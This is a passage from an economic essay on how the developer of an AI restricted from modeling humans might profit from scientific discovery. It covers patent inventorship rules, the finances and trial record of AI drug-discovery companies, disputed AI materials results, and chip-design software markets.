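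Another approach compares what a company earns from its research with what the research adds to output everywhere. This is difficult because one company's research helps others that use similar technology but hurts those that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how much companies overlapped in their patents and, separately, in their sales. In a 2010 draft, Bloom and colleagues gave the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel, which all worked on similar technology, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers and only Motorola and Intel in chips. They also used changes in tax credits, which lead companies to do more research for reasons unrelated to new scientific opportunities. They found that research returned at least twice as much to society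 as to the company that paid for it.

Using data up to 2015, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) estimates that the return on research is 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the company. On that estimate, a company keeps roughly a quarter of the benefit, over ten times Nordhaus's figure. The two approaches measure different things. Lucking and colleagues estimate how much an extra dollar of research adds to the output of publicly listed companies, which probably misses part of what customers gain from better products.

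Inventors' typical share is therefore probably somewhere between 2 and 25 percent. An AI developer that sells to laboratories gets only part of that.

### Four ways to charge for one discovery

The developer's share depends on how it charges. Suppose a restricted system finds a drug that is worth $10 billion to society after all costs. Patients and insurers gain $6.5 billion more than they pay, and the other $3.5 billion is profit. The drug brings in $6 billion of sales, on average 15 years after the project begins, and costs $1 billion to make and sell. Clinical trials cost $1.5 billion, on average five years in. That includes trials of nine other drugs the AI proposed, all of which failed.

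The developer could charge for all this in four ways:

- *A fee per use.* The drug company pays $2 million for computation on each of the ten projects.
- *A license per seat.* The drug company pays $10,000 a year for each of 200 scientists, for five years.
- *Milestones and royalties.* The drug company pays $2 million when each project starts, $80 million in stages as the successful drug passes its trials (on average eight years in), and 5 percent of sales.
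- *Owning the discovery.* The developer pays for the trials, sells the drug and keeps the profit.

The last column of the table discounts each payment by 10 percent for every year of waiting. None of the figures subtracts the cost of training or running the AI.

| | Who bears the risk of failure | When the developer gets paid | Total for the developer | Share of $10 billion | Value at the start |
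|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per use | Drug company | Within months | $20 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| License per seat | Drug company | Yearly, for 5 years | $10 million | 0.1% | $8 million |
| Milestones and royalties | Both | Mostly after 8 to 15 years | $400 million | 4% | $130 million |
| Owning the discovery | Developer | After about 15 years | $3.5 billion | 35% | $270 million |

Fees and licenses pay quickly and are safe for the developer, but the developer earns no more from the project that found the drug than from each of the nine that failed. Arrow's paradox helps explain why. The drug company can't know in advance which answer will be valuable, so it pays what such answers have been worth on average, or less if another AI company offers a lower price. With a license, the developer also risks scientists using the AI more than expected and costing more to serve.

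Royalties solve the problem of valuing an idea in advance, because the drug company pays most of the money once the drug's value is clear. But the developer then depends on a partner that may abandon a promising drug for its own reasons. Arrow observed that payment by results exposes inventors to large risks, only some of which they can insure against. If each of the ten projects has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that none succeeds. Arrow thought the best a private company could do was to run many projects, each small compared with its income. A large AI company could do that more easily than a new developer whose only product is a restricted system.

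Owning the discovery brings in by far the most in total, but discounting removes most of its advantage. Its value at the start is only about twice that of the royalties, and the developer has to risk $1.5 billion on trials to get it. Much of the $3.5 billion is a reward for testing, manufacturing and selling the drug rather than finding it. A developer that did all this would be a drug company, with a large staff to deal with regulators, doctors and insurers, and its AI would be little help to that staff.

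### Whether anyone can patent the result

Royalties and ownership both depend on keeping copies off the market, which usually requires a patent. American patent examiners now follow the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and allows only a person to be an inventor. That person must have had a specific solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan." A chemist who gets a catalyst by asking an AI for one that works below 200 degrees may not qualify as its inventor.

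The patent office rarely checks whether the people named on an application are the real inventors. It presumes they are, according to Renner Otto's *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, an analysis by a patent law firm, so the question will be tested when somebody challenges the patent in court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a law firm's warning to clients, points out that the patent office's guidance doesn't bind judges. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patents ruled that an AI can't be an inventor, but Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions* notes that the court left open whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help.

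An April 2026 ruling makes a challenge more dangerous for the patent's owner. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case about an omitted human inventor, the same court confirmed that a patent listing the wrong inventors is invalid if its owner can't correct the list (Crowell, *Who Invented That?*, 2026). Naming one true inventor is not enough. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* considers how this could affect patents on inventions made partly by AI. If a court decided that the AI was in effect a joint inventor, the owner couldn't correct the list, because the law doesn't allow an AI to be named.

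商傳媒 reports advice to keep records of what people contributed to an invention. A scientist who gives the AI particular patients' genetic data and tells it which genes to look for has a better claim to the invention than one who asks for every possible cancer treatment. Creatively selecting from the AI's results and testing them can also help. Human contributions may be harder to show with a restricted system than with a general assistant. When scientists develop an idea in a long conversation with a general assistant, the transcript may show which parts were theirs. With a restricted system, they might submit a formal specification and get back a finished answer, which would be good evidence that the machine found the solution.

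Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that doubt about who invented something should lower the price of AI-assisted inventions. If a court struck down the patent on the $10 billion drug and cheap copies cut total sales from $6 billion to $1.2 billion, royalties would fall from $300 million to $60 million. If manufacturing and selling costs fell in proportion to sales, the owner would lose $500 million. Fees and licenses wouldn't change.

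European rules are similar but leave less room for this kind of challenge. The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor, and in 2021 its appeal board rejected applications that named an AI as the inventor. But the office doesn't check whether the named person made the invention, and competitors can't oppose a patent there simply because it names the wrong inventor.

Neither system allows patents on mathematics as such. Anyone whose AI proves a theorem may gain prestige, and perhaps customers who take the proof as a sign of the AI's ability, but can't charge people for using the theorem.

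Rivals may not need to copy a discovery, because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to find. Suppose a developer spends $200 million trying 20 kinds of catalyst, at $10 million each, before one works. A rival who learns which kind worked can try that one for $10 million. Patents can help rivals do this, since an application must describe the invention publicly. Teece observes that competitors can often design around a patent at modest cost, and capable AI should make that cheaper.

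### Worse or merely slower

Drugs are the best case for a restricted system. Teece finds that patents protect new chemicals unusually well, and a rival that designs around a patent has to put its own molecule through trials. AI may shorten the search for that molecule from years to days, but the trials still take years, and that wait is also the developer's main problem.

Secrecy can protect industrial processes. A petrochemical catalyst's most important properties depend on its physical structure, and customers can't work out how to produce that structure by analyzing the catalyst, so they have to keep buying from the inventor. Teece mentions Universal Oil Products, a research company that developed oil-refining processes, as proof that a specialist in invention can survive when protection is strong. The company may be the closest precedent for a restricted system's developer, since it sold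 technical knowledge to companies that already had the factories. However, trade secret law doesn't stop rivals from discovering the same process independently, and good AI might help more of them do so.

General assistants also leave most of their value with users. If a company spends $5 on staff to answer a complaint and an AI does it for 50 cents, the AI's developer receives a tenth of the value. That is a larger share than the 4 percent from royalties on the drug, and the money arrives within a month. The company also pays again for the next complaint, whereas anyone can reuse a theorem for free.

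An hour of technical work can still pay well. A developer that charges for computation can charge a chemist as much as it charges a call center, and the chemist may be willing to pay more. With usage fees, a restricted system's weakness is that it has fewer customers. But these fees give the developer almost none of the value of great discoveries, and that value is why technical work looks so lucrative to optimists such as Hubinger.

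For theorems, algorithms and basic science, the restricted system's problem is worse than a general assistant's, because its developer would never collect the money, however long it waited. Income from drugs and secret processes mostly just takes longer to arrive, and a developer that could wait 15 years might collect a few percent of what its discoveries are worth. But the developer of a general assistant could sign the same royalty agreements and pay its bills in the meantime by having the assistant answer customer complaints.

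## The business record of AI drug and materials discovery

AI drug companies have tried charging fees, collecting royalties and owning their discoveries, and most have spent far more than they have earned. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, cites an estimate that investors have put about $60 billion into the field since 2019. Sales of AI for drug discovery were about $2.5 billion in 2025. None of these companies deliberately keeps models of humans out of its AI, but a system with that restriction could design molecules.

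### From target to approval

A new drug usually starts with a *target*, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent, safe in animals and practical to make. A company then tests it on people in three phases and asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's figures for the three phases.

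| Step | Usual time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule worth developing | About 4.5 years | |
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? (20 to 100 people) | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? (up to several hundred patients) | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3: is it better than the alternative, and safe in large numbers? (300 to 3,000 patients) | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
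| FDA review | 8 to 12 months | Most |

By these figures, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. A successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from the start of Phase 1 to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), partly because of long gaps between trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that those gaps grew by three months in 2025. The best-known cost estimate, made at Tufts University in 2014, is $2.6 billion per approved drug, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years.

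AI has mainly shortened the first step of drug development, finding a molecule worth developing. Insilico Medicine, a drug company listed in Hong Kong, says this typically takes it 13 months, compared with 4.5 years for the industry. Nobody outside the company has verified this. If it's true, a project that would have taken 15 years takes about 11.6. At a discount rate of 10 percent, receiving the same income 3.4 years sooner makes it worth 38 percent more at the start of the project. But the company doesn't get more time to sell the drug without competition, because a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing and companies file soon after they find the molecule.

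The savings in money are smaller. Insilico says getting its best-known drug, rentosertib, ready for trials cost about a tenth as much as a conventional program, which it puts at over $400 million. Saving $360 million would lower the $2.6 billion cost of an approved drug by only about a seventh, since most of that cost comes from trials, failures and waiting.

### How often AI's molecules succeed

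Molecules that fail less often could be worth more than molecules found faster. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first count of trial results for AI-discovered molecules, using the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. They found that 80 to 90 percent passed Phase 1, well above the historical average, but only about 40 percent passed Phase 2, which is typical.

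These percentages come from few drugs. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The research firm PitchBook compared the 40 percent Phase 2 rate favorably with a current industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But if AI made no difference and each of the ten drugs had a 29 percent chance, four or more would still succeed about one time in three.

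AI could plausibly help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule: whether it is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 tests the theory of the disease, and even a perfect molecule won't help patients if its target isn't what makes them ill. The Phase 1 result may also overstate how much AI helps. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs have pursued well-understood targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Much of the data also came from the companies themselves.

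Newer counts show the same pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison of small drug companies' AI programs with similar companies' programs that didn't use AI. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programs passed Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the others, but they did no better in Phase 2. Too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. The largest recent count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque and Sai-Palm), found 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2.

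Improving Phase 1 success alone doesn't change the economics much. With the FDA's figures for the later phases, raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 87.5 percent would get 8 of every 100 drugs through all three phases instead of 6. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 33 to 50 percent instead would get nearly 10 through. To do that, a restricted system would have to model disease better than today's AI does. The restriction would allow this because it rules out models of minds but still permits models of organs such as the liver and lungs.

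### The drugs closest to approval

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on November 18, 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved that year by October 9, but the agency doesn't record whether AI helped find them, so whether any approved drug was AI-discovered depends on what people count as AI discovery.

The one partial exception began in early 2020, when researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its AI to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug sold by Eli Lilly. Trials supported the idea, and the FDA approved the new use in 2022. The new use was valuable, but BenevolentAI didn't own the drug, so the sales went to Lilly.

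Rentosertib is the leading drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is being tested against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that stiffens the lungs. In a Phase 2 trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. The 95 percent confidence interval for the highest dose was 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Only 67 percent of patients on that dose finished the treatment, compared with 88 percent on the placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking another drug for the disease. Insilico dosed the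 first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Insilico plans to treat about 320 people for 52 weeks.

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much further ahead. The Japanese company Takeda tested it against a placebo and an older pill, apremilast, in two Phase 3 trials of 693 and 1,108 adults. After 16 weeks, 33.4 percent of patients on zasocitinib in the first trial had completely clear skin, compared with 2.9 percent on apremilast and 0.7 percent on the placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026). In the second trial, the figures were 25.2, 4.3 and 1.1 percent.

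Takeda then compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), Bristol Myers Squibb's approved drug for the same target, in 606 patients. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. Stein Gold (2026), the trial's lead investigator, reported in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of patients, compared with 13.9 percent for Sotyktu. The FDA is expected to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

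Zasocitinib may not count as an AI drug. Other scientists had already established its target. Around 2016, the American company Nimbus Therapeutics and its software partner Schrödinger began designing the molecule, mainly with simulations that calculate from the laws of physics how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. They also used some machine learning, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus disputes the AI label. The reliance on physics makes zasocitinib a better precedent for a restricted system, because a physics simulation contains nothing about people.

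### Where the money from zasocitinib went

Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib in December 2022, soon after the drug had done well in a Phase 2 trial. It paid Nimbus $4 billion and promised up to $2 billion more if yearly sales reach $4 billion and then $5 billion. Takeda also took over Nimbus's obligation, under a legal settlement, to pay Bristol Myers Squibb if the drug met certain goals. Zasocitinib later beat Bristol Myers Squibb's competing drug.

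Schrödinger, which had helped found Nimbus and still owned some of it, reported receiving about $147 million from the sale in 2023, or 3.7 percent of the $4 billion. Nimbus's other owners, who had paid for years of laboratory work and trials, received nearly all the rest.

Schrödinger's $147 million is a very good return for a software company on one drug, but a small part of what Takeda's psoriasis drug may earn. Some analysts expect yearly sales to peak at $5 billion if regulators also approve it for other diseases, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If sales average $3 billion a year for ten years, Schrödinger will have received about 0.5 percent of the total.

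Schrödinger's money arrived about seven years after the design work began, compared with 15 years for most drug income, because Nimbus sold the drug halfway through trials and left Takeda to pay for the rest. The developer of a restricted system could copy this by taking shares in small drug companies in exchange for the use of its AI. It would need shares in quite a few, though, because Nimbus is an unusual success, and each company would need investors willing to pay for trials.

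### What the other companies have earned

The rest of the field has done worse, apart from Insilico.

| Company | Money | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion, which bought Exscientia in 2024 | Lost $464 million on revenue of $59 million in 2024; lost $117.5 million in the first quarter of 2026 | Several drugs in early and middle trials; dropped three in 2025 |
| BenevolentAI | Cut costs by $56 million after its main drug failed | Left the stock market in 2025 |
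| Insilico | Expected revenue of $102.5–106.5 million for the first half of 2026 | One drug in Phase 3 and several in earlier trials |
| Isomorphic Labs | Raised $2.7 billion in 2025 and early 2026 | No known drug in human trials |
| Xaira | Started in 2024 with over $1 billion | No known drug in human trials |

Exscientia, based in Oxford, put the first AI-designed drug into human trials in January 2020, after less than a year of research. Its Japanese partner abandoned the drug two years later because it hadn't met the trial's criteria. Recursion, a Utah company that uses AI to find patterns in images of cells, bought Exscientia for $688 million in shares.

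These companies have received only a small fraction of the announced value of their deals. When Recursion and Exscientia completed their merger, they said their partnerships could bring in more than $20 billion. They had collected about $450 million, slightly less than Recursion lost in 2024 alone. The rest depends on drugs passing trials, and partners may lose interest before then. In October 2025, Bristol Myers Squibb dropped an Exscientia drug as part of a general cost-cutting program, ending most of a deal worth up to $1.2 billion.

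Recursion has also had trouble repeating early results. In a trial of its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, lesions shrank in half of the patients on the high dose and 28 percent of those on the placebo. The effect did not last, and the company stopped work on the drug in 2025. A more promising drug, for people who develop hundreds of growths in the bowel, reduced those growths by a median of 43 percent in 13 weeks, but the trial had only 12 patients and no placebo group. Takeda had made the molecule, and Recursion used AI to find this use for it. Recursion licensed the drug, whereas BenevolentAI had only suggested a new use for baricitinib.

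BenevolentAI's own main drug was an eczema cream. The company's AI had picked the drug's target from a large map of connections between genes, diseases and drugs. In a trial with 91 adults, the cream was safe but didn't relieve itching or inflammation, and within weeks the company announced up to 180 layoffs. The molecule was good but aimed at the wrong target, which is the same weakness that shows up in the Phase 2 success rates.

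Insilico has the best financial record. It earns most of its revenue by licensing molecules to larger drug companies before the expensive trials. In 2024 it took in about $86 million and lost $17 million, and it forecast more revenue for the first half of 2026 than it earned in all of 2024. A few large payments can make such figures jump from one half-year to the next, but the figures suggest that a company can come close to covering its costs by selling molecules. Insilico's revenue is still tiny by the standards of companies that sell general assistants, such as Anthropic, which took in an average of about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026.

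Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, has raised far more than Insilico and delivered less. Lilly and Novartis paid it $82.5 million at the start of partnerships that could be worth nearly $3 billion. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected human trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. On November 25, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an anonymous tracking page, still listed no patient who had taken an Isomorphic drug. Estimates of how much the company has raised vary. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) puts this year's figure at $5 billion. Investors are clearly willing to fund AI for science that has no products, at least when Alphabet backs the company and a Nobel Prize winner runs it. But neither the investment nor the partners' fees show that the AI can find drugs that work.

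### Materials

New materials don't have to pass clinical trials, so their inventors might expect to get paid sooner. But the scientific record is shorter than it is for drugs, and researchers have disputed its two most famous results.

DeepMind presented GNoME, a system for finding new crystals, in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). GNoME proposes crystals by changing known ones and predicts the energy of each. DeepMind repeatedly checked the promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and trained GNoME on the results. A crystal counts as stable if breaking up into other compounds wouldn't lower its energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials, and about 381,000 of them still looked stable when also compared with each other. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

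The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. More than 18,000 of the compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which battery manufacturers would not want to use. Many others were small variations on known materials. DeepMind also gave the stable structures away, so it won't earn much from them even if they prove valuable.

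The second result came from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix and heat powders. Its software uses X-rays to identify the product and tries another recipe if the first one fails. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had assumed that two similar metals would occupy separate, orderly positions in the crystal, but chemists already knew that such metals were likely to share positions at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that people could analyze the data better than the software did, but that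 the aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do.

The A-Lab measured its results, and experts still disagreed about what it had made. This matters for a restricted system because its supposed strength is work that anyone can check by measurement. A customer would want crystallographers to review such claims before building a factory.

By the end of 2025, investors had put about $1 billion into four young companies in this field. Lila Sciences, which works on both medicines and materials, had raised $550 million. Periodic Labs, whose founders include a leader of the GNoME project and a former head of research at OpenAI, started with $300 million. CuspAI, which is looking for materials that remove pollutants from water, had raised $130 million. Orbital Materials, which has worked with Amazon on capturing carbon dioxide at data centers, had raised at least $16 million. None of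 the four has published its revenue, so these figures reflect investors' hopes rather than sales.

### The work that involves people

Most of the delay in getting a drug to patients comes after the technical work that AI has sped up, and much of that delay involves people. Companies have to persuade patients to join a trial and stay in it. According to the IQVIA Institute, finding enough patients offers the largest opportunity to shorten trials. Regulators have to agree that a trial measures the right thing and that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

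Doctors then have to prescribe the drug, and insurers have to cover it. Bristol Myers Squibb expected Sotyktu to earn more than $1 billion a year, but pharmaphorum reports that it brought in $291 million in 2025, three years after its launch. Zasocitinib's better results should make it easier to sell, though Takeda will still need a sales force to tell dermatologists about them.

A restricted system could do little of this, but it might not lose many customers. Buyers of commercial software would have to hire people to turn their wishes into specifications. Large drug companies already employ people to run trials and talk to doctors, and their chemists already describe what they want in measurable terms, such as a molecule that blocks one protein and leaves a similar one alone.

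The restriction could matter more as discovery gets faster. If Insilico takes 13 months to find a molecule, an AI that halved that time would save about six months. A general assistant that helped hospitals find suitable patients, answered their questions and drafted documents for regulators might cut a year or more from the 10.5 years that follow. Drug companies might then pay more for the assistant than for the faster discovery AI.

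Several of these companies already rely on AI that reads or writes ordinary language. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Beyond Legacy Tools*, Insilico's target-finding software searches 40 million documents, including patents and trial reports. Insilico has also added a chatbot to the software. Recursion's scientists can run its tools by typing requests in English to a language model. Periodic and Lila are building their AI scientists around large language models. Dogum reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved into biotech this year.

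Schrödinger's physics simulations and Isomorphic's models of molecular structure depend much less on language models, but scientists have to choose which problem to use these tools on. Language models mostly help with that choice, and many AI drugs have failed in Phase 2 because the choice was wrong.

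## Chip design and scientific software as examples of profitable technical tools

Companies that sell chip design software, known as *electronic design automation* (EDA), have made steady profits for decades, while few AI drug companies have been profitable for even a year. The main EDA products are close to restricted systems because they work with transistors, wires and signals and contain no models of humans. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a division of the German company Siemens sell most EDA software.

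### From a description to a chip

A chip designer starts by writing code that describes what a circuit should do, such as add two numbers each time a clock ticks. *Synthesis* software turns this description into a network of logic gates, small standard circuits that the chip factory can make. *Placement* software gives each gate a position, and *routing* software draws the wires between them in a dozen or more layers. A large chip has tens of billions of transistors, so nobody could do this by hand.

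Each choice affects many others. Suppose the clock ticks once per nanosecond. A signal has to get through its gates and wires before the next tick, and engineers call the time left over *slack*:

slack = time allowed − time taken

If the gates take 0.7 nanoseconds and the wires take 0.4, the slack is −0.1 nanoseconds, and the chip may give wrong answers at that speed. The software can move the gates closer together, but that may lengthen the wires to other gates. It makes adjustments like this across millions of paths.

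*Verification* continues throughout the design process. Engineers simulate the circuit, use mathematical proof to confirm that the gates still match the original code, and check the layout against the factory's rules, such as how close together two wires may be. None of these checks requires knowledge of people. But they can only compare the chip with what the engineers specified, and people still have to decide whether the specification is right.

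Chip makers can't do without electronic design automation (EDA) software, because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive. The patterned plates for printing an advanced chip cost tens of millions of dollars, manufacturing takes months, and nobody can rewire a chip after selling it. In 1994, Intel set aside $475 million to replace Pentium processors that sometimes got division wrong. The American government used this dependence against China in May 2025, when it restricted sales of EDA software there. It lifted the restrictions about five weeks later during trade talks.

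### What the companies earn

| Company | Yearly revenue | Profitability | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | $9.8 billion (year to October 2026) | Adjusted operating margin of 41.6% (quarter to July 2026) | $2.1 billion, 34% of revenue (2024) |
| Cadence | About $6.4 billion (2026 forecast) | Adjusted operating margin of 44.1% (quarter to September 2026) | $1.5 billion, 33% of revenue (2024) |
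| MathWorks | About $1.5 billion | Private, but describes itself as profitable | Unpublished |
| Schrödinger, software only | About $180 million (2024) | The whole company lost $187 million | About $200 million, including drug research (2024) |

Synopsys's revenue includes $3.03 billion from Ansys, according to Xinhua's *Synopsys reports record quarterly, annual revenue as net income declines* (2026). Ansys makes programs that calculate how air flows over a wing or heat spreads through an engine. Synopsys agreed to buy it for about $35 billion and completed the purchase in July 2025. The price was 14 times Ansys's sales the year before, so buyers put a high value on dependable income from technical software.

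The margins come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Synopsys Q3 2026* (2026) and Pham (2026), in *Cadence Design Systems (CDNS) Q3 2026 Earnings*. They are "adjusted" figures, which make the companies look more profitable because they leave out shares given to employees and many acquisition costs. By ordinary accounting, Synopsys's profit fell by 41 percent to $790 million, or 8 percent of revenue, and the Ansys purchase accounts for much of the gap between the two measures. Cadence has had the same problem, to a lesser degree, since it bought an engineering-software business from Hexagon, a Swedish company.

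MathWorks sells MATLAB, a programming language for engineering calculations that many universities teach. Schrödinger sells the physics simulations behind the psoriasis drug zasocitinib. Providing the software costs Schrödinger only about a fifth of its software revenue, but it has spent far more than the remaining four-fifths on research, much of it for its own drugs. In late 2025 it decided to stop taking those drugs into clinical trials by itself.

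### A small share of a large industry

The ESD Alliance (2026), the design industry's trade group, reported quarterly sales that total $21.2 billion for 2025. That is equal to 2.7 percent of the year's chip sales, which were $791.7 billion according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). Software brought in less than the $21.2 billion, because the total includes services and ready-made circuit designs that chip makers license. Those designs made up 41 percent of the sales reported in the ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

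The share has since fallen by almost half. EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* (2026) reports design revenue of $5.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026) reports chip sales of $403.3 billion. The whole design industry's revenue was therefore 1.4 percent of chip sales, and revenue from the software alone was 0.8 percent.

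Chip sales more than doubled in a year as companies built AI data centers, but design revenue grew by only 12 percent. EDA companies mostly charge for the use of their tools, and a chip maker doesn't need more engineers to sell more copies of the same chip or to raise its price. Even the seller of a tool that an industry can't work without may therefore collect less than one cent for each dollar its customers earn. Sales of ready-made circuit designs grew by 20 percent, and their sellers, such as the British company Arm, often collect a royalty on every chip. A restricted system that could design good circuits might earn more from licensing them than from charging engineers to use it.

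At the rate of early 2026, chip-design software brings in about $13 billion a year. Ansys, MathWorks and Schrödinger's software raise the total to roughly $18 billion, about a seventh of the $130 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together take in. Including Autodesk and Dassault Systèmes, which sell software for designing buildings and machines and bring in around $7 billion each, would raise the share to about a quarter.

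The technical market looks even smaller next to spending on frontier AI. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, one AI developer was spending as much in a year as the whole world spends on chip-design software. Investment in AI infrastructure is larger again. EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that it is a main reason the industry's statisticians expect chip sales to grow by about $800 billion in 2027. That increase is more than 40 times the $18 billion.

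If a restricted system won a fifth of the $18 billion, which would be a remarkable success, it would earn about $3.5 billion a year. Synopsys and Cadence together spent about that much on research in 2024. The precedent therefore supports the case for a company that spends a few billion dollars a year on research, but not for one that tries to match the largest AI developers.

A restricted system might earn more than today's tools if it did some of engineers' work itself in addition to helping them. Suppose a chip designer costs $250,000 a year and uses $50,000 of software. An AI that did half of the designer's work for a tenth of what that half costs now would bring in $12,500, raising the software bill by a quarter. If it could charge half of what that work costs now, it would bring in $62,500 and more than double the bill. If the same ratios held for all technical software, the $18 billion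 would become about $22 billion or $40 billion. The price would depend mostly on whether customers could get the same work from someone else.

### Why customers stay

EDA companies keep their prices up partly because switching tools is risky. Chip makers have years of scripts, trained staff and half-finished designs that depend on their current tools. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 million a year for its tools and a rival vendor offers equally good ones for $8 million. If switching carries a 1 percent chance of delaying the next chip by three months, and that delay would cost $200 million in profit, the expected loss cancels the first year's saving.

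New design tools also need certification from chip factories. Each new manufacturing process has its own rules and electrical behavior, and factories such as Taiwan's TSMC certify that particular tools handle them correctly. The work starts long before customers can order chips, and the factory has to share confidential details with the software company. Few factories would do this for a tool with no customers, but an uncertified tool would struggle to attract any, because they would be risking an expensive chip on it.

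Customers also rent the software for a fixed period, often about three years. Synopsys ended its last financial year with about $14 billion of orders that it hadn't yet counted as revenue, and EconoTimes' *Cadence Raises 2026 Revenue-Growth Outlook to 21% After Revenue Rises 22%* (2026) gives $8.2 billion for Cadence. Each company therefore has well over a year of sales under contract, which is far more security than a drug-discovery company has while it waits for royalties.

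The large companies have few rivals to undercut these prices, partly because they buy competitors. In 2012, Synopsys bought Magma, a competitor in placement and routing. Siemens entered the business in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics, then the third-largest EDA company.

### What a newcomer could copy

Renting software by the year is easy to copy, but the other protections take a long time to build. A new developer could avoid the wait for certification by using a certified tool to check its AI's work. The AI could propose a layout, and the customer could run the usual Synopsys or Siemens checks before sending the design to the factory, so the customer would hardly have to trust the AI.

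That would help the newcomer win customers but not keep them. If a customer can test one AI's layout in an afternoon, it can test three and buy from whichever is best or cheapest that month. The certified checker would still be hard to replace, so its owner might keep most of the profit. This is awkward for a restricted system, because its work is supposed to be easy to check.

In other fields, how easily a developer can keep its customers varies. Aircraft makers trust simulation programs that engineers have checked against real tests for decades, and students who learn MATLAB often want to use it at work. But a proof checker accepts a valid proof from anyone, so a developer that sold mathematics would have almost no way to keep its customers. A restricted system for all of science would also have to earn trust separately in each field.

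The developer of an AI barred from modeling humans would also need many employees. The companies that the ESD Alliance tracks have about 71,000 employees, or one for every $315,000 of yearly revenue. Many of these employees help customers use the tools, work that such an AI couldn't take over.

### Reinforcement learning and the Google dispute

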